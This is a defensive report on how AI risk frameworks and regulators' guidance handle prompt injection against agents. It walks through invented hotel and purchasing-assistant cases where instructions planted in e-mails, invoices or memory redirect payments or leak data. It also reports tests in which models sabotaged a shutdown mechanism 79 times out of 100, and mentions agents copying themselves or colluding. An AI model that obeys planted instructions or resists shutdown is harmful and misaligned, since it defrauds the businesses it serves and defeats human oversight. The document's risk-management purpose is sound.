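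Many of the practices work just as well against an injected agent. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend least privilege (1.1), a strict list of permitted network addresses with a monitored gateway (1.5), and mechanisms to block or terminate an agent quickly (1.7). These limit what an agent can do, whatever its reason. Single-use infrastructure (1.2) is especially useful because the operator discards the environment after each task, so a poisoned note left there can't affect the next task, provided that the agent's memory isn't stored elsewhere. The advice to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations (1.8) also applies, since an attacker who hijacks a capable agent can use its skills.

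Other practices need changes. Clear instructions about the scope of a task (1.3) may keep an agent from going beyond it by accident, but an attacker's text gives the agent competing instructions. Red-teaming the controls (1.9) has to include tests with instructions planted in outside content. The warning about channels an agent could use to copy its own model weights (1.4) matters little to a hotel that only rents access to a model.

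Practices for later stages include securing the monitors, collecting evidence and verifying containment before an agent resumes work. For an injection, the evidence has to include the outside text, and containment has to cover every place where that text could still reach an agent.

Practice 2.2 recommends drills, which many organisations probably need. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, says few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures, and The Future Society's report found that response capacity "exists on paper only". The hotel could run a drill by planting a harmless false note in a copy of its agent's memory. The night staff would then have to stop the agent, find the message that created the note and remove every copy of the note. If they can't find the message, the hotel probably needs better logs before it gives the agent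 any more permissions.

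## How have regulators and standards bodies adapted these frameworks for agents?

NIST has not finished its control overlays for agents, so the hotel had to adapt general advice to its booking agent. But during 2026, a US bank regulator, the government of Singapore, a university research centre and a group of national cybersecurity agencies published guidance on agents.

The OCC, short for Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks in the United States. On 4 November it issued *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, a guide for the examiners who inspect those banks. Singapore's guidance is for any organisation that deploys agents. The country's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced it in Davos in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's press release. The current version, IMDA's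 *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), dates from May and takes account of feedback from more than 60 companies. (IMDA is Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.)

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at UC Berkeley published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February. It is the adaptation closest to the AI RMF because it keeps NIST's functions and subcategory numbers. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four colleagues wrote the profile because they think frameworks built around a single model can't adequately address agents, which make independent decisions. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies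 of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

| Document | Approach to outside content | What separates high risk from low | Must anyone comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC framework | An agent's permissions and tools count as part of the attack surface | Consequences, transfer of agency and human oversight | No, but banks must operate safely and lawfully |
| Singapore framework | Access to untrusted web data makes an attack more likely | Separate factors for impact and likelihood | No, but organisations stay legally accountable for their agents |
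| Berkeley profile | The agent itself counts as untrusted | Levels of autonomy, from L0 to L5 | No |
| Joint guidance | Narrow access limits what an attacker could reach | A cut-off: low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only | No |

### How a bank examiner would look at an agent

The OCC divides its framework into sixteen components and groups them under six pillars:

| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
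|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human review, performance monitoring, reporting |
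| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, suppliers, internal audit |

Human review and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars, so the table has 18 entries.

Most of the OCC's framework would be familiar to a bank. Under the permitted-use component, a bank may document what an agent is for, what it is not for, which data and systems it can use, and when a person should review or suspend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, the record may also cover "who or what may invoke it". For an agent that reads e-mail, the bank should also record who can send it e-mail, because a stranger can plant an instruction in a message without invoking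 the agent. The agent then reads the instruction when an employee asks for a summary of the inbox.

The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. A false payment is an operational risk and a badly judged loan is a credit risk, whether or not an AI agent made them. Each loss therefore goes to a department that already knows how to handle it. But one planted instruction could cause a false payment, a data leak and a bad loan, and three departments might each record one incident without noticing that the agents involved share a weakness. The framework may help examiners trace how a risk spreads between categories. It doesn't require banks to add up their AI risk, but a bank that uses one model in many agents would be wise to do so.

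### The payment agent and the drafting assistant

The OCC suggests a bank could apply stricter controls as the potential consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. The bank can classify its systems by those consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how far the bank lets the system decide and act in place of an employee) and the degree of human oversight, but technical sophistication is not one of the criteria. In the framework's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps employees with internal drafts.

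Suppose the simple agent has one rule, which is to pay any invoice of up to $5,000 from a listed supplier. It handles 400 invoices a day, and nobody reviews the payments until the end of the week. If a fraudster gets false suppliers onto the list, as much as $2 million could leave the bank in a day. The drafting assistant might run on the most advanced model available, but an employee reads each draft and decides whether to use it, so a typical bad draft wastes only a few minutes of staff time.

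The ranking is sensible, and it corrects the common mistake of reserving the strictest controls for the most advanced models. A bank that did this would review its drafting assistant much more closely than its payment agent, even though the payment agent could do more harm.

For outside content, though, the technology still matters because it affects how an attack works. A rules-based program only compares an invoice's supplier and amount with its rule, so it can't follow an instruction hidden in the invoice, as the drafting assistant can. The attacker has to submit an invoice that satisfies the rule. The bank can therefore use the OCC's criteria to decide how strict its controls should be, but it has to look at the technology to decide which controls it needs. The payment agent needs someone to verify new suppliers and changed bank details, while the drafting assistant needs tests with planted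 instructions.

The assistant belongs in a low tier only if all it does is draft. Web access would give it a way to leak data, and if it drafts assessments of loan applicants, it has the same weakness as the bank's advisory agent in the earlier example. The possible factors listed in Morrison Foerster's summary cover both problems. They include the consequence of the decision, whether anyone can reverse it, the sensitivity of the data, the scope of the agent's permissions and its connections with other systems.

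The framework also contains a method for sorting agents into tiers, but the OCC labels the method "illustrative". A bank can therefore set its own boundaries between tiers, and two banks may put the same agent in different tiers.

### Other ways to rank agents

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely it can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The two can vary independently, so an agent with great autonomy might be confined to a sealed sandbox, while one with very little might have access to the payroll.

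The Singapore framework separates the factors that affect impact from those that affect likelihood. Impact depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change data as well as read it, and whether anyone can undo its changes. For example, an agent can reschedule a meeting but can't take back an e-mail it sent to someone outside the organisation. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, and how much an outside supplier limits what the organisation can see of the agent.

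Access to external systems is on both lists because an agent can do more damage if it can send data out and is easier to attack if it takes data in. Of the four documents, this one comes closest to the basic definition of risk as likelihood combined with consequences. It would lead a team to ask about outside content even if nobody there had heard of prompt injection.

Organisations still have to turn the factors into decisions. IMDA includes an example from Dayos, a Singapore company that replaced its system for handling internal IT requests with an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

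| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 2 | 30% | Diagnosing failed connections between systems | Propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, putting new software into service | Nothing |

According to Dayos, the switch took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The tiers are clear and easy to apply, and keeping the agent away from the most dangerous tenth of the work is a good use of risk avoidance. But all three questions are about the effects of an honest mistake, and none is about who could have written the request.

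Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible. That is true if the agent resets the wrong person's password by accident, but not if an attacker posing as an employee requests the reset. The attacker will also confirm the request, and although the company can change the password again the next day, it can't retrieve the files the attacker copied in the meantime. A reviewer audits only a sample of these actions, about every other week, and might never look at that one. Dayos may well verify identities in some other way, but any company that copies the three questions should add a fourth about how someone could deliberately misuse the action.

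Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a critical review of the Berkeley profile, reports that the profile recommends defining an agent's autonomy on a scale from L0 to L5. These levels help a company plan how much supervision an agent needs. They are a poor guide to how much damage it could do, because two agents on the same level can have very different tools. The OCC's payment agent, which follows a single rule, would presumably have a low autonomy level but still be able to cause serious damage.

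Agencies from the five allied countries known as the Five Eyes took the most cautious position. *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that they recommend organisations never give agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. According to TechInformed, the US National Security Agency described the guidance as focusing on critical infrastructure and the defence sector. The advice suits those readers because a hijacked agent could do especially serious harm in their systems.

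Taken literally, the May guidance conflicts with the OCC's framework for banks. The OCC lists credit decisions, payments and fraud detection among the normal uses of AI that its examiners will review. Hardly any of that work is low-risk or non-sensitive, so a bank that followed the guidance strictly would have few agents for examiners to review. US government agencies issued both documents, six months apart.

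Different documents could lead the hotel to different decisions about its booking agent. If the hotel limits the agent to the sender's own booking, a successful attack costs at most about $150. Under the criteria for banks, the agent might rank as low risk because the consequences are small, even though it acts without supervision. But it reads guests' names and requests, so a hotel that interpreted "non-sensitive" literally couldn't use it at all. I think the hotel would be right to use the agent, because the limit holds even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. The operator of a power station should follow the stricter advice.

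### What they recommend for outside content

IMDA gives the most direct advice on untrusted text. Its table of risk factors contrasts an agent that uses only an internal knowledge base maintained by trusted employees with one that can read untrusted data on the web. For complicated systems, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping every workflow to see how untrusted data can move through it. The hotel used essentially the same method to find dangerous routes. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency explains the technique in a separate draft document.

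The distinction between internal and external sources can be misleading. The customer database in the Salesforce attack was internal, but strangers could write to it, so the important condition is that trusted people maintain the source.

The framework also covers how planted text can spread. IMDA lists memory poisoning among the common threats to agents, and notes that agents working together often share their context and memory, which makes it more likely that a prompt injection will expose sensitive data. On the other hand, using several agents lets a company give each one only the tools for its own job. How much this division helps depends on what the agents can pass to each other. For example, it helps if the agent that reads a hotel guest's messages can give the booking agent only a date and a room number, but not if it can forward whole messages, because the booking agent is then as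 exposed as before.

Singapore's technical measures include least privilege, limits on writing to databases, sandboxes for running code, and lists of trusted servers, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. The server lists protect a company from tools that attackers build to steal data, but they don't guarantee that text from a trusted server is safe, as the instructions in Alibaba Cloud's error messages showed.

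The bank framework covers outside content less directly. Morrison Foerster's account of the cybersecurity component doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but it says examiners may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface. For example, a bank that gives its e-mail agent access to the payment system has made itself easier to attack, even though it has added no new website or server.

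The framework's data governance component also covers data that a system creates, such as prompts, logs and stored feedback. A bank could use this component to track outside text after an agent copies it into a note or summary, though the bank would have to identify this use itself.

Under the framework, a bank's resilience arrangements may also cover outside agents that interact with the bank through its normal channels. Few organisations have planned for this source of outside text. Suppose a customer's AI assistant, with the customer's permission, writes to the bank's service agent to query a charge. If the assistant read a malicious web page an hour earlier, its message could carry the attacker's instruction to the bank's agent under a verified customer's name. The bank can't inspect the customer's assistant, so it has to limit what any message can make its own agent do.

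The Berkeley profile treats the agent itself as untrusted. Stanford Law School describes the reason as agents' demonstrated potential to subvert human control, which doesn't assume that they mean harm. The risks the review singles out, such as agents copying themselves or colluding with one another, mostly begin with the agent rather than with an outsider's text. Limits on an agent's permissions also work when it is obeying an attacker, but a security team would still need to map the sources of outside text and test the agent with planted instructions.

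The joint guidance sorts the dangers into five areas, which TechInformed lists as privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. An injection can span several of them. In the hotel's leak, the agent could send e-mail to any address (privilege), the builder let a guest's text create a permanent note (design), and the agent followed the note (behaviour). A team that assigns each area to a different person should also have someone trace attacks across all of them.

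### Human approval and off switches

All four documents give people a role in supervising agents, but they differ on when a person should step in. The OCC distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may choose between them according to the consequences, the agent's autonomy, whether the action is reversible and the number of actions. The number matters because one employee can carefully approve ten transfers a day, but not ten thousand. To be on the loop, a person must also be able to intervene in practice, and someone watching a dashboard can't do that while an agent completes 50 payments a second.

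IMDA says that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. It recommends requiring human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before irreversible or high-stakes actions, and regularly auditing whether the approvals still work. An organisation can monitor how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. This is consistent with the result of Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

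A one-second response to a long request is stronger evidence of carelessness than a low rejection rate, which isn't proof on its own. The surest check is to insert a few fake dangerous requests and count the refusals, as Anthropic did.

IMDA also published a case study on OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. It advises organisations to enforce human approval through the system around the model where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt. This is probably the case study's most valuable advice for handling outside content. If the hotel relies on an instruction to "always ask before cancelling a booking", an attacker can plant a message saying that the manager has already approved. Booking software that requires a code from an employee would block the cancellation even if the agent accepted the message as true.

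The Berkeley profile recommends that a person check the agent when it reaches a threshold, such as a certain time without supervision, a certain number of requests to other software, or a request for something outside its scope. A Stanford Law School review objects that an agent searches, decides and delegates in one continuous run, so it has already made the important decisions by the time a threshold triggers a check. The review would instead require approval before any sensitive action.

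The objection is right about thresholds that count actions. Suppose the hotel reviews its agent after every 50 tool calls. A hijacked agent needs only two calls to read the guest list and email it, so the review can come as many as 48 calls too late. The objection is weaker against the trigger for requests outside the agent's scope, because software can hold such a request until a person approves it. Counting still helps against slow attacks, such as one in which the agent leaks one guest's details in every tenth message.

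There is a similar dispute over shutdown. The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards to stop the agent from getting around either. It cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Stanford Law School objects that the profile doesn't explain how a shutdown mechanism would survive an agent that works around it, and that stopping one agent doesn't stop others it has already given tasks and access keys.

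The point about other agents is serious, and the hotel's plan has to deal with it by revoking access in every connected service. But the review's alternative also calls for some scepticism. It recommends controls from the same author's catalogue of 48, including one that compares an agent's intended actions with the approved ones in a trial run and blocks any mismatch. The author offers no test results for these controls. A trial run can also miss an attack from outside content, since an agent following injected instructions may choose an action the hotel has approved, such as sending a confirmation, but send it to the wrong person.

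### How voluntary is voluntary?

None of the four documents creates a legal duty. The OCC wrote its framework for bank examiners, who have power over the banks they inspect. But banks don't have to use it to assess their own systems, and it sets no enforceable standards, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC still expects all of a bank's activities to be safe, sound and lawful, whether or not they involve new technology.

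A bank would be unwise to ignore the framework on those grounds, because examiners who have read its chapter on agent permissions are likely to ask about them. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes a precedent in separate guidance on the models banks use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the older guidance, SR 11-7, was legally a rule despite its label. Its replacement leaves out generative and agentic AI, but the article predicts that examiners will still ask banks how they monitor and test such systems, and the framework could help banks anticipate those questions.

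The framework is not binding on banks, but the underlying law is. If an agent pays criminals because nobody limited its access, the examiner can criticise an unsafe practice without citing the framework. Singapore's framework is also voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A company that ignored the advice and then leaked its customers' data would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

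The Berkeley profile comes from a university and is not binding, so its influence depends on its quality. The joint guidance is also advisory, but a ministry or large company could require its suppliers to follow parts of it by writing them into contracts.

### Certificates and the law

A customer who wants more than a supplier's word can ask for a certificate. The best-known international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews it uses to run its AI work. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages AI rather than the security of a particular agent. The hotel's software supplier could hold a valid certificate and still sell an agent that obeys instructions planted in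 a message it reads.

The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems, from design to end of life. ETSI lists indirect prompt injection among the threats the standard is meant to address. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, but a buyer can write it into a contract and ask for evidence on each requirement.

AIUC-1 is a standard written for agents. Resilient Cyber's *AIUC-1* describes its safeguards as testable by an outside assessor. The standard's nine security requirements include testing against attacks, detecting hostile inputs, filtering, enforcing access privileges and preventing unauthorised actions. Another requirement covers data leaks between customers of the same service. SOC 2, a common audit for cloud companies, covers the separation of customers' data in the underlying infrastructure, but not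 cases where an agent mixes their data in its context.

This is closer to what the hotel needs than a certificate for a management system. A buyer should still ask how many attempts the assessor made and whether the attackers could adapt.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article lists data poisoning, manipulated pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty seems broad enough to include it.

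The Act classes systems that filter job applications as high-risk, which would include the recruiter's CV tool described at the beginning. A candidate who hides the words "approve this CV" in white text is trying to change the tool's output, so the provider, meaning the company that puts the tool on the market, would need measures against this. An employer who buys the tool has separate duties, such as using it according to the instructions. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The hotel's booking agent probably isn't high-risk, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it, even if the agent could do the hotel a lot of damage.

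The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its purpose, whereas under the OCC's approach a bank's criteria can start from what the system can do. An agent that can pay suppliers $2 million a day may therefore fall outside the EU's high-risk category, while a simple program that ranks applicants for a part-time job falls within it. The Act mainly protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and largely leaves companies responsible for their own losses.

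Under the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024, Article 15 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should check the amended timetable for their type of system before making plans, and buyers who need protection sooner can ask for the same measures in the contract.

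## What does the whole process look like for one agent?

A manufacturer wants an AI assistant for its purchasing department. The assistant would read suppliers' e-mails, attachments and web pages, look up orders in a database, send e-mail, and propose payments for a clerk to approve. The company and figures are invented to show how one decision moves through all four functions of the AI RMF.

### Govern: an owner and two limits

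The finance director becomes the risk owner because one false payment could cost $500,000, far more than the purchasing manager's budget could cover. The head of IT security becomes the risk manager. Under NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), the owner is accountable for keeping the risk within the company's requirements, while the manager runs and monitors the controls.

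The company also needs a risk tolerance. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) distinguishes this from risk appetite, which is a broad statement by senior leaders. In one example, a retailer's leaders want minimal website disruption (appetite), and regional managers may permit outages of up to four hours for no more than 5% of customers (tolerance).

The manufacturer's directors will accept small losses in return for faster purchasing, but no loss that would delay wages or payments to suppliers. The finance director turns this into two limits:

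- No successful attack may cost more than $25,000.
- The expected loss from attacks may not exceed $50,000 a year.

The company needs both, because a rare but ruinous loss can have a modest yearly average. It should set them before testing. Under Measure 2.6 in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), an organisation demonstrates that residual risk doesn't exceed its tolerance, but this demonstration means little if the organisation chose the tolerance to fit the results.

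### Map: what the assistant reads and reaches

| Source | Who could write to it | Data within reach | What a planted instruction could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | Anyone who knows the address | All orders, prices and bank details | An e-mail that gives one supplier another's prices |
| Attachments | The sender, or whoever made the file | The same | A proposal to pay the attacker |
| Web pages | The site's owner, or anyone who can post there | The same | A request to a web address that contains prices |
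| Notes in the order database | Staff, who often paste in suppliers' text | The same | Any of these, weeks later |

The assistant has all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so it shouldn't act without supervision. The clerk provides some supervision, but a clerk who approves hundreds of routine payments may miss a false one. In the most expensive attack on the map, an attached invoice contains instructions for the assistant to propose paying a $500,000 order into a new bank account and to describe the account as already verified.

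The company estimates that the assistant would save $300,000 a year in staff time, so after Map it initially decides to proceed to testing.

### Measure: from test results to an expected loss

The assistant would read 200,000 outside items a year. To estimate how many are malicious, staff examine 20,000 items from the previous year and find two with planted instructions. That is 1 in 10,000, or 20 attacks a year. With only two found, the sample is consistent with anything from about 2 to 72 attacks a year, even if staff missed none.

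The security team then plants instructions in a copy of the system:

| Source | Attacks tested | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Attachments | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| Web pages | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The company can't simply use a rate published by the model's developer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that two systems built on the same model can fail in very different ways, depending on their guardrails, prompts and retrieval. The company's own 2% is also uncertain. Because of chance in the tests alone, the true rate could be roughly 1% to 4%, and a more skilled attacker could succeed more often.

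The $500,000 comes from the company's largest regular invoices, for which public records would be a poor substitute. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) collects 31 public events with known costs, including a $575 million settlement over the Equifax data breach, but uses them only to check the scale of its loss estimates. None of the events is an insurance claim involving an AI agent, and they don't show how often such losses occur.

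The expected loss for a year is then:

- 200,000 items × 1/10,000 = 20 attacks
- 20 attacks × 2% = 0.4 successes
- 0.4 successes × $500,000 = $200,000

NIST calls the $500,000 the single loss expectancy and the $200,000 the annualized loss expectancy. Both exceed the finance director's limits.

The $200,000 is an average, and under these assumptions the company will never lose exactly that amount in a year. If the attacks are independent, it has about a 67% chance of losing nothing, a 27% chance of losing $500,000 and a 6% chance of losing $1 million or more. The finance director will probably find "a one in three chance of losing at least $500,000" easier to judge than an average. NIST gives an example in this form, in which an organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

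### Manage: fewer successes or smaller losses

The company considers two ways to reduce the risk. A filter that costs $20,000 a year would halve the success rate to 1%. The chance of at least one success would fall to about 18%, and the expected loss to $100,000. Both loss figures would still exceed the limits, because a successful attack would cost as much as before.

The alternative is to remove some of the assistant's powers so that a success costs at most $20,000:

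- The payment software accepts no more than $20,000 of the assistant's proposals a week. Clerks prepare all other payments without it, and the accounts team checks each week's payments before the next allowance begins.
- While the assistant reads a supplier's message, it can open only that supplier's orders and can write only to the address on file.
- A separate session with no access to orders reads web pages and returns only prices and delivery dates.

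The limit has to apply to the weekly total. If it applied to each payment, a hijacked assistant could split $500,000 into 25 proposals of $20,000.

With these restrictions, the expected loss is 0.4 × $20,000, or $8,000 a year. The chance of a successful attack is still 33%, but the company can afford one. The weekly limit also caps the cost of an honest mistake by the assistant. *MATRA* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a case study of the OpenClaw assistant, where giving an agent read-only access to a database lowered one risk from "High (6)" to "Moderate (3)". Those scores are the assessors' ratings, so they don't measure how much money the restriction would save.

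The restrictions cost more than the filter because clerks have to prepare the larger payments. If this takes $60,000 of staff time a year, the assistant saves $300,000 − $60,000 − $8,000 = $232,000, compared with $180,000 with the filter and $100,000 with neither.

A more flexible system might recover some of the lost time. *RATION* (2026) applies risk-based access control to agents, building on a 2004 proposal to make acceptable risk an explicit part of access decisions. Such a system could, for example, allow a large payment to a long-standing supplier and refuse a small one to a new account. But it needs a risk estimate for each action, and this company's estimates are too rough for that.

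Insurance adds little once the restrictions are in place. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* explains that an insurer pays only the part of a loss above the deductible, up to the policy limit. A policy with a $25,000 deductible would pay nothing for a $20,000 loss. The company therefore adopts the restrictions and accepts the remaining risk. It doesn't add the filter, which would cost $20,000 and save only $4,000 a year because the restrictions already cap losses.

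### One persistent attacker

The calculation so far assumes 20 attacks a year. Now suppose one attacker makes 200 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 98%.

The attempts may not be independent, because a 2% success rate can arise in different ways. If every malicious text works one time in 50, depending on the random element in the model's answer, then sending the same text 200 times gives a 98% chance of at least one success. If instead one text in 50 works every time and the rest never do, sending the same text 200 times gives only a 2% chance, while sending 200 unrelated texts gives 98%. An attacker who learns from each failure could need far fewer attempts.

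If each attempt has a 2% chance, 200 attempts still produce four successes on average, whether the successes are spread out or come together. Four successes would cost $2 million without the restrictions but at most $80,000 with them, and less if several fall in the same week, because they share one allowance. The $80,000 maximum is still above the annual limit of $50,000, so the company needs to notice such an attacker early.

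### If the inputs are wrong by a factor of ten

The sample of 20,000 items allowed for anything from 2 to 72 attacks a year, so an error of this size is quite possible. NIST recommends testing which uncertain inputs affect the result most. These are the expected losses per year:

| What differs from the estimates | No extra controls | Success rate halved | Loss capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $200,000 | $100,000 | $8,000 |
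| Ten times the attacks, or ten times the success rate | $2 million | $1 million | $80,000 |
| Both of these | $20 million | $10 million | $800,000 |
| A tenth of the attacks, or a tenth of the success rate | $20,000 | $10,000 | $800 |
| An uncapped success costs $5 million | $2 million | $1 million | $8,000 |
| An uncapped success costs $50,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| A capped success costs $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

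Capping the loss beats halving the success rate in every row. Errors in the number of attacks or in the success rate can't change that ranking, because they affect all three columns by the same factor. The ranking could change if the company overestimated the uncapped loss and the cap also failed, so it should test the payment limit at least as carefully as the model.

Other conclusions don't hold when the inputs change. The 33% chance of a successful attack becomes 4% with 2 attacks a year and 98% with 200, so the company shouldn't rely on that figure. It also can't be sure that its losses will stay under $50,000 a year, because the capped loss exceeds that in three rows.

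It is also uncertain whether the restrictions pay for themselves. They cost $60,000 a year and prevent $192,000 of expected losses if there are 20 attacks, but only $19,200 if there are 2. With 2 attacks, the company would do better on average without the restrictions, but it would still need them to meet the $25,000 limit on a single loss. The finance director should know when signing that the company would then be paying a net $41,000 or so a year to rule out a 4% chance of losing $500,000.

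Using a single best guess for each input can also make the average loss look too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates separate ranges for the number of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from every range and calculates the result. A simple version can be calculated by hand. If 2, 20 and 200 attacks a year are equally likely, the average is 74, and the expected loss without extra controls is $740,000 instead of $200,000. With the cap, the expected loss is $29,600, still within the limit.

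### The written risk entry

NIST advises organisations to keep monitoring the risks they have accepted, using key risk indicators that warn when a risk is approaching the tolerance. The company can calculate its indicators from the $50,000 limit. With the cap and a 2% success rate, each attack adds 2% × $20,000 = $400 to the expected loss, so the company reaches the limit at 125 attacks a year. If it detects about half of them, it would see roughly five confirmed attacks a month at the limit. With only 20 attacks a year, it would reach the limit at a success rate of 12.5%, which it rounds down to 10% for safety.

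These triggers would expose the persistent attacker after about ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the attacker would have roughly an 18% chance of succeeding at least once by then.

A review takes time, so the company also needs conditions for switching the assistant off immediately. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, in which the US privacy group EPIC summarises NIST's suggested actions, includes using metrics to decide whether to bypass or deactivate an AI system. As conditions, the company chooses events that staff can recognise without knowing how the attack worked. It also makes sure clerks can take over the inbox, because under Measure 2.6 a system should be able to fail safely.

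The finance director signs the entry below, which follows a shortened form of NIST's template for a detailed risk record. A summary goes into the company's main risk register so that the directors can compare this risk with others. The draft NIST guide *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) recommends using technology risk registers in this way.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
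|---|---|
| Risk | If an outsider plants an instruction in content that the purchasing assistant reads, the assistant may propose a false payment or disclose order data. |
| Before the restrictions | 20 attacks a year, 2% successful, $500,000 per success. Expected loss: $200,000 a year. |
| Response | Reduce the loss per success to $20,000 through the weekly payment limit, access to one supplier's orders at a time, and a separate session for web pages. Cost: $60,000 a year. |
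| Accepted risk | Expected loss of $8,000 a year and up to $20,000 per success. The number of attacks could be wrong by a factor of ten. |
| Owner | The finance director. The head of IT security manages the controls. |
| Review trigger | Every six months, and within five working days of: five confirmed attacks in a month; a success rate above 10% in tests; a new model version, content source or tool; or a proposal to relax any restriction. |
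| Switch off immediately if | Money or another supplier's data reaches an outsider through the assistant; the payment software accepts more than $20,000 of its proposals in a week; the accounts team misses a weekly check; or the logs stop recording what the assistant reads and does. |
| Who may switch it off | Any purchasing clerk on duty. IT security then revokes the assistant's access to e-mail, orders and payments, and clerks take over the inbox. |
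| Who may restart it | Only the finance director, after IT security has found the cause and repeated the tests. |

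## Do the frameworks make systems more secure?

Evidence that a control works does not by itself show that a framework works. The manufacturer's payment limit caps false payments through a hijacked assistant at $20,000 a week, but the finance director could have set that limit without reading the AI RMF, and another company could work through all 72 subcategories without thinking of it.

In AI RMF 1.0, published in January 2023, NIST wrote that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work with the AI community. No such evaluation seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

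There appears to be no direct evidence on whether adopting the frameworks leads to fewer successful attacks, which is the most important question. Several studies examine whether the frameworks cover the known attacks, and a few surveys relate loosely to whether organisations adopt them.

### How many organisations use them?

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes the AI RMF as widely adopted, but a reliable adoption rate is hard to find. NIST may not have one either, since in January 2026 it asked the public how far developers and deployers of agents had adopted the relevant guidance.

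The nearest substitutes are surveys about AI governance in general. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them in 2026. According to its *The AI Security Gap* (2026), 90% believed employees in their organisation were using AI. Only 38% of organisations had a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and 25% had no active policy, according to BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* (2026). Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026), produced with the software company konaAI, found a similar gap among 193 compliance, ethics, risk and audit leaders. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework in place.

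None of these figures measures use of the AI RMF. A formal policy might be a single page telling staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot, and compliance officers can differ on what counts as "strong".

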